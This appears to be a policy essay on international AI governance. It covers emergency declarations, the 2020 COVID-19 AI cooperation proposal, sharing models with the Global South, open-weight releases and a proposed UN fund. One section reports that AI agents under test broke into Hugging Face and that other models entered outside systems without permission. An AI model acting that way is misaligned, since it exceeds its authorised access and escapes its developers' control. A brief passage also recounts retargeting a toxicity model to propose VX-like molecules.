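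Later writers on AI emergencies have thought more than Luengo-Oroz did about how emergency powers could be abused. Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, writes in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* (first published in TIME) that any extraordinary powers should be lawful, proportionate and open to review. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends judicial limits and strict transparency for national emergency powers over AI.

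WHO has some safeguards of this kind: it publishes the names of its committee members, and its recommendations expire. But Mullen, Potter and colleagues report in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* that critics have found the committees' reasoning opaque and inconsistent with the regulations. Restricting what a declaration permits would probably protect people better than procedure alone. If a declaration allowed others to verify and label videos but not to remove them or cut off the internet, a wrong or dishonest one would do much less damage, though some dangerous fakes would stay online.

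### Speed and the major powers

The best answer to the criticism of slowness is to settle as much as possible beforehand. Truby defines an AI emergency, which Luengo-Oroz does not, as an extraordinary event, caused by AI, that risks severe harm across borders and is too much for any single country to handle. The definition includes events where people only suspect that AI is involved, so governments would not have to wait for proof. Truby also proposes a severity scale, a named global coordinator, a 24-hour contact point in every country, and official radio messages in case people can no longer trust what they see online. He wants the UN to run this with existing institutions.

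Chatham House likewise recommends drafting agreements before a crisis. It cites an American-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The example shows only that a finished draft saves time once governments want an agreement, and in this case they took years to want one. Chatham House also expects multilateral forums to be too slow during an AI emergency and would rely on private diplomatic channels and teams of experts.

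Opposition from the major powers is harder to plan around. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the paper behind Chatham House's recommendations, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) see little reason for the major powers to change their positions in normal times, because the US can regulate its own companies if it wants to and China will not let outsiders inspect its models' confidential parameters. The US, which has the most powerful AI companies, has also withdrawn from WHO, the model for Luengo-Oroz's proposal.

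GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* points out that Chinese rules and the laws of California and New York all require companies to report serious AI incidents. China is also extending its national emergency framework to advanced AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But The Future Society's *AI security policy* notes that "reporting is not response", and a company's report to its own government does not alert other countries.

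Supporters of global AI governance could go ahead without the major powers. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency. In the copy on Singapore Law Watch, they suggest that willing states, scientists and companies start the work without waiting for unanimity. Africa's public health agency set a precedent in August 2024, when it declared a continental emergency over mpox a day before WHO declared a global one. A group of countries could likewise declare an AI emergency, and could send experts to help verify election videos. It could not make an American or Chinese company change a model unless its members' markets were large enough to give them leverage.

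Chatham House thinks cross-border response teams are most feasible among allies that already share intelligence, with the international network of AI safety institutes as their base. This is probably the quickest way to get working teams, but it gives up much of what Luengo-Oroz meant by solidarity, because a poor country at risk of ethnic violence is unlikely to belong to the alliance. Truby prefers the UN partly because it could give technical help to countries without advanced AI of their own.

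### Influence campaigns and the Hugging Face break-in

Wilkinson and colleagues expect that governments may cooperate only after a crisis makes inaction too harmful. Russian and Iranian influence campaigns were the nearest events in 2026 to the election-day scenario, though they did not match it closely. OpenAI reported on them in October, and their effects were mixed.

These results suggest a limit to Bullock and Luengo-Oroz's $7.80 experiment, which showed that political text had become cheap to produce. Propagandists still have to get people to read and believe it. Declaring a global emergency over every such campaign would soon make declarations easy to ignore. These campaigns may be more dangerous when people are already frightened. A study described in Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) found that people use AI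 tools after crises to create and spread more persuasive falsehoods.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both of Luengo-Oroz's scenarios involve people misusing AI or relying on a faulty model, but here the agents themselves did the damage. His letter also mentions "unexpected functioning states" in AI models, which could cover the break-in. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, a developer's loss of control calls for immediate international escalation whether or not anyone has been harmed, so the break-in might have qualified, although the election videos would not. Truby has since written a second TIME essay about AI that escapes human control. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the Centre for International Law at NUS, summarises his answer as a UN-backed framework with agreed triggers,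 shutdown measures and one authorised channel for communication.

The documented response came mainly from companies and METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic examined its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and METR investigated the break-in. No international body was responsible for coordinating them, a gap that *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* identifies for AI incidents in general. The European Commission came closest to an international role. The Next Web (October 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. By then about three months had passed, and the Commission was regulating companies that operate in Europe, with no mandate to organise help for anyone else.

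## The 2020 COVID-19 proposal: shared data, open models and the Global South

WHO declared a global health emergency over COVID-19 a little over three months after the solidarity letter appeared. In May 2020, Luengo-Oroz and eleven co-authors published a comment, *Artificial intelligence cooperation to support the global response to COVID-19*, on how AI researchers should respond. The co-authors came from Global Pulse, UNESCO, WHO, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's agency for communications technology) and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The group complained that researchers were publishing quickly but sharing little that others could use. Some 200 papers had come out in under four months, but few described a system ready for use. Dozens of data-sharing efforts were unconnected, and hardly anyone shared trained models.

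Luengo-Oroz had asked for some of this before the pandemic. In *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*, he called for digital public goods and gave managing pandemics as one example. He also wanted AI research to aim at the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030. He thought too much research served internet businesses or academic benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their models.

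### Few systems were ready for hospitals

The evidence for the comment's diagnosis is in a much longer review, *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Applications against COVID-19* (Bullock, Luccioni and colleagues, 2020), which Luengo-Oroz wrote with three colleagues at Global Pulse and one at Mila. It covers a selection of papers released between 1 January and 10 April 2020 on finding drugs and vaccines, diagnosing patients, and the spread of both the virus and false information about it. It concludes that very few of the systems were mature enough to use.

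Diagnosis from chest scans was the most common clinical application. Most of these papers relied on small, poorly balanced datasets and flawed tests, and had no plan for integrating the model into hospital work. Poor balance can make a useless model look good. If 95 of 100 test scans show healthy lungs, a model that calls every patient healthy is right 95% of the time but misses all five patients who are ill.

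Some commercial tools, however, were certified as medical devices, and hospitals in several parts of the world were using them. In one project, a model outlined the infected areas of lung scans, radiologists corrected its mistakes, and the researchers used the corrections to train it further. After 200 scans, the time a radiologist needed for a new scan had fallen from more than 30 minutes to under 5, though this does not show that patients recovered any better.

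Bullock and colleagues were mapping the field and did not set out to measure whether the tools helped. A later group in the Global Partnership on AI reported scoring 84 pandemic tools and choosing the 36 most promising for closer study, though a promising tool may still fail in a hospital.

In the harshest assessment, published in 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues, many of them at the University of Cambridge, reviewed models that used chest scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020, examined the 62 that passed their quality checks, and concluded that none of the models had potential for clinical use. The 2020 comment was therefore right that the field was immature and, if anything, understated the problem.

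### Sharing trained models as well as data

The comment proposes common standards and open data, sharing of validated pretrained models, rules that make this lawful and safe, and cooperation among regulators. To illustrate model sharing, suppose a hospital in Madrid trains a model on 50,000 chest scans. It can send the model's parameters, which are a file of numbers, to a hospital in Maputo without sending the scans. The second hospital then continues the training with perhaps 500 scans of its own, far fewer than it would need to train a new model. For this reason, Bullock and colleagues call AI models "a compact form of knowledge sharing", provided that the models run on little energy and computing power.

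The comment also listed obstacles to the proposal. Some hospitals lack the computers even for the shorter second round of training. Hospitals also need documentation to know which patients a model learned from, and local validation to know whether it works on their own. Privacy remains a problem even when the scans stay where they are, because a model's parameters can retain traces of individual records. Intellectual property is another obstacle, since a company that trained a model on a hospital's scans may not want competitors to have it. Cooperation among regulators would help mainly with validation, because a regulator could then rely on tests done abroad and check only what differs at home.

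Others took a similar position in 2020. In *Using artificial intelligence to help combat COVID-19*, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, urged governments to encourage shared datasets and models and to give researchers enough computing power. In other work on pandemic research, the OECD found that data sharing had reached unprecedented levels but that standards were missing and trust in some of the data was low.

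Roberts and colleagues found problems caused by poorly documented open data. Several teams had used a public set of scans from young children as their examples of patients without COVID-19, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could score well on these by telling adults from children. Other public collections combined earlier ones under a new name, so a team could unknowingly test a model on scans used to train it. Because the data were open, these mistakes spread more easily. Of the obstacles in the comment, documentation and validation probably deserved to come first.

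*The CLAIRE COVID-19 initiative* describes how volunteers from CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, built a curated collection of datasets in two months for finding existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. Keeping such a collection accurate for years usually requires paid staff. GISAID, which Bullock and colleagues cite, may be a better model for the comment's proposal. Scientists founded it more than a decade before the pandemic to share influenza sequences, and it was later used to share sequences of the new coronavirus. Its users must identify themselves and agree to credit the laboratories that contribute, which gives those laboratories a reason to share. However, some scientists have complained that GISAID's decisions about access are opaque.

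By 2026 UN bodies had also moved away from treating release as sufficient. According to UN ODET's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026), a press release from the UN's technology office, an AI system must demonstrate public value, accountability, safeguards and local relevance to qualify as a digital public good. The underlying study, by the United Nations University, refers to the Digital Public Goods Standard, which Asian Development Bank's *ADB, UN Partners Release New Research on AI Systems* (2026) describes as the requirements for being open, reusable and in line with the SDGs. The university reports that very few AI systems meet the standard. In his 2019 letter, Luengo-Oroz asks only that developers create and release models. The 2020 comment, which adds validation and local adaptation, is much closer to the later UN position.

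### Models for places with tuberculosis, camps and poor connections

The comment's case for including the Global South rests on the fact that a model can work well in one place and badly in another. Its clearest example is a chest X-ray model, which needs different training where tuberculosis and HIV are common. Like COVID-19, tuberculosis damages the lungs, and HIV can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray.

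Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model flags 90% of COVID-19 patients, half of tuberculosis patients and 5% of everyone else. Of 1,000 patients at one hospital, 100 have COVID-19 and 20 have tuberculosis. The model flags 144 people, and about 63% of them have COVID-19. Of 1,000 patients at a second hospital, 100 have COVID-19 and 200 have tuberculosis. The model flags 225 people, and only 40% of them have COVID-19. Worse, the 100 tuberculosis patients it flags might go to a COVID-19 ward and wait for the wrong treatment. Testing the same model at the first hospital would not reveal this problem.

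Epidemic models have similar limits. Many are based on the assumption that people can isolate at home, which makes little sense in a refugee camp where families share taps and latrines. On a small island, a few arriving flights may determine the course of an outbreak, and everyone may depend on one hospital. Models that predict cases from internet searches also need adjusting, according to Bullock and colleagues. A team could train one in a country with plenty of data and use it in a country with little, but would have to account for differences in population and culture.

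The comment also points out that language tools covered a few hundred of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that health apps must work without an internet connection. Luengo-Oroz has since worked on the second problem. In 2024 he and colleagues from Spotlab and several Spanish institutions described an AI system that runs on a smartphone attached to a microscope and detects the parasites behind filariasis, a group of tropical diseases caused by worms. The project is good evidence that his interest in poorer countries outlasted his UN job, but it reveals little about his later views on releasing models openly.

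Whether a model suits a place also depends on the health services there. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes AI that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It saved many patients' sight because an existing network of clinics could treat the people it identified. Without such a network, a health ministry might do better to spend its money on nurses than on adapting a model.

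### Access to AI and a say in how it is made

A country can have access to AI without having any influence over it. A Global Solutions Initiative policy brief on open-source AI distinguishes between who uses AI, who develops it, who benefits from it and who governs it. The 2020 proposal mostly concerns using AI and, to a lesser extent, developing it. The hospital in Maputo could retrain its copy of the model and so control how that copy behaves, but it would have no say in which disease the original team works on or whether that team releases a better version.

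Bullock and colleagues want researchers to give priority to "local unmet needs", and they expect regions with less capacity to concentrate on their own most important problems. They also mention building up national health systems. But they mainly envisage proven solutions that spread around the world and are adapted to each place. They do not explain who decides that a solution is proven, or how poorer countries would take part in setting the standards. This is defensible in an emergency, when a clinic with no radiologist needs a working tool sooner than it needs a say in the standards, but it is less satisfactory as a permanent arrangement.

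The Scientific Panel considers influence the larger problem. According to its *Preliminary Report*, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models, so they make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The Panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access but lose practical control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems fit local needs.

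Language also remains a problem. The Panel estimates that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for AI systems to include them properly, but models still produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards written elsewhere can also miss local dangers, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. In November 2026 the Panel published a brief on the value of countries testing systems in their own languages, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. Such testing would give countries more influence than the 2020 comment offered, because they could use evidence of where a model fails when they bargain.

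Countries' attendance at AI governance meetings has improved faster than their control over the technology. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that were not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July 2026 had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Attending the two-day meeting in Geneva may help a government find allies, but it does not give that government a say in what OpenAI or Alibaba trains next. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, goes further and argues that the UN's approach strengthens the concentration its Panel describes.

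### Company releases and the problem of misuse

Open-weight models have improved greatly since 2020. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to matching OpenAI's closed model o1 on mathematics and coding tests. A university in Nairobi could download R1 for free, which is a success for the part of Luengo-Oroz's argument about access.

It is still not what he and his co-authors proposed. Models like R1 are general-purpose, and nobody has validated them for reading X-rays in a particular clinic. Companies also choose what to release and when to stop. Alibaba has published the parameters of many models in its Qwen series, but it did not publish those of Qwen2.5-Max, which it released in January 2025. The Panel rates outsiders' control over an open-weight model as only "medium", because they can adapt it but cannot reproduce it without the training data. Control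 is greatest where outsiders take part in the whole development process, which the Panel describes as rare.

Size is another difference. Bullock and colleagues wanted models that need little computing power. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs a terabyte of memory, or at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, just to load. Most district hospitals could only use such a model over the internet, on someone else's computers. Smaller open models run on a laptop, but they are further behind the best closed ones.

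Open release also helps people who want to do harm. They can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and its maker cannot see or stop this. The Panel points out that this same lack of control protects poorer countries, because a company cannot withdraw the model from a hospital or government that depends on it.

How serious this objection is depends on the model. It hardly applies to the comment's main example, software that looks for pneumonia, because a criminal would have little use for it. It applies more to some of the drug-discovery tools in the companion review, which predict whether a molecule is toxic so that chemists can avoid it. In 2022 researchers at an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, reported that, as an experiment, they had set such a model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including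 the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be as toxic. The objection is strongest for general-purpose models that can write code for cyberattacks, but such models hardly existed when Luengo-Oroz called for open release.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but others can download the model and train it on that material. A more convincing reply is that developers could release narrow medical models to everyone, give vetted laboratories access to drug-design models on terms like GISAID's, and withhold general models whose abilities are too dangerous. This fits the 2020 comment, which asked for rules and validation, better than it fits the 2019 letter, which called for open release without qualification. But it would leave poorer countries dependent on foreign companies for the most capable models.

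### The proposed Global Fund for AI

Downloading a model is free, but running, adapting and checking it cost money. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In remarks published by the United Nations, he said this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. Luengo-Oroz and his co-authors had identified most of the same gaps in their 2020 comment.

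Dividing $3 billion equally among the 118 countries that were absent from AI governance discussions would give each about $25 million. If an AI chip costs $30,000, that would buy around 800, with nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff. Countries would get more from sharing chips. Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Each region would have to agree on whose projects run first.

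Work on skills has made some progress. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that by July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on building AI capacity. It also quotes Guterres as saying that a third of humanity is still offline, which limits what these efforts can achieve. The Fund was still a proposal when he spoke in Barbados on 23 November. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments and companies to pay for it.
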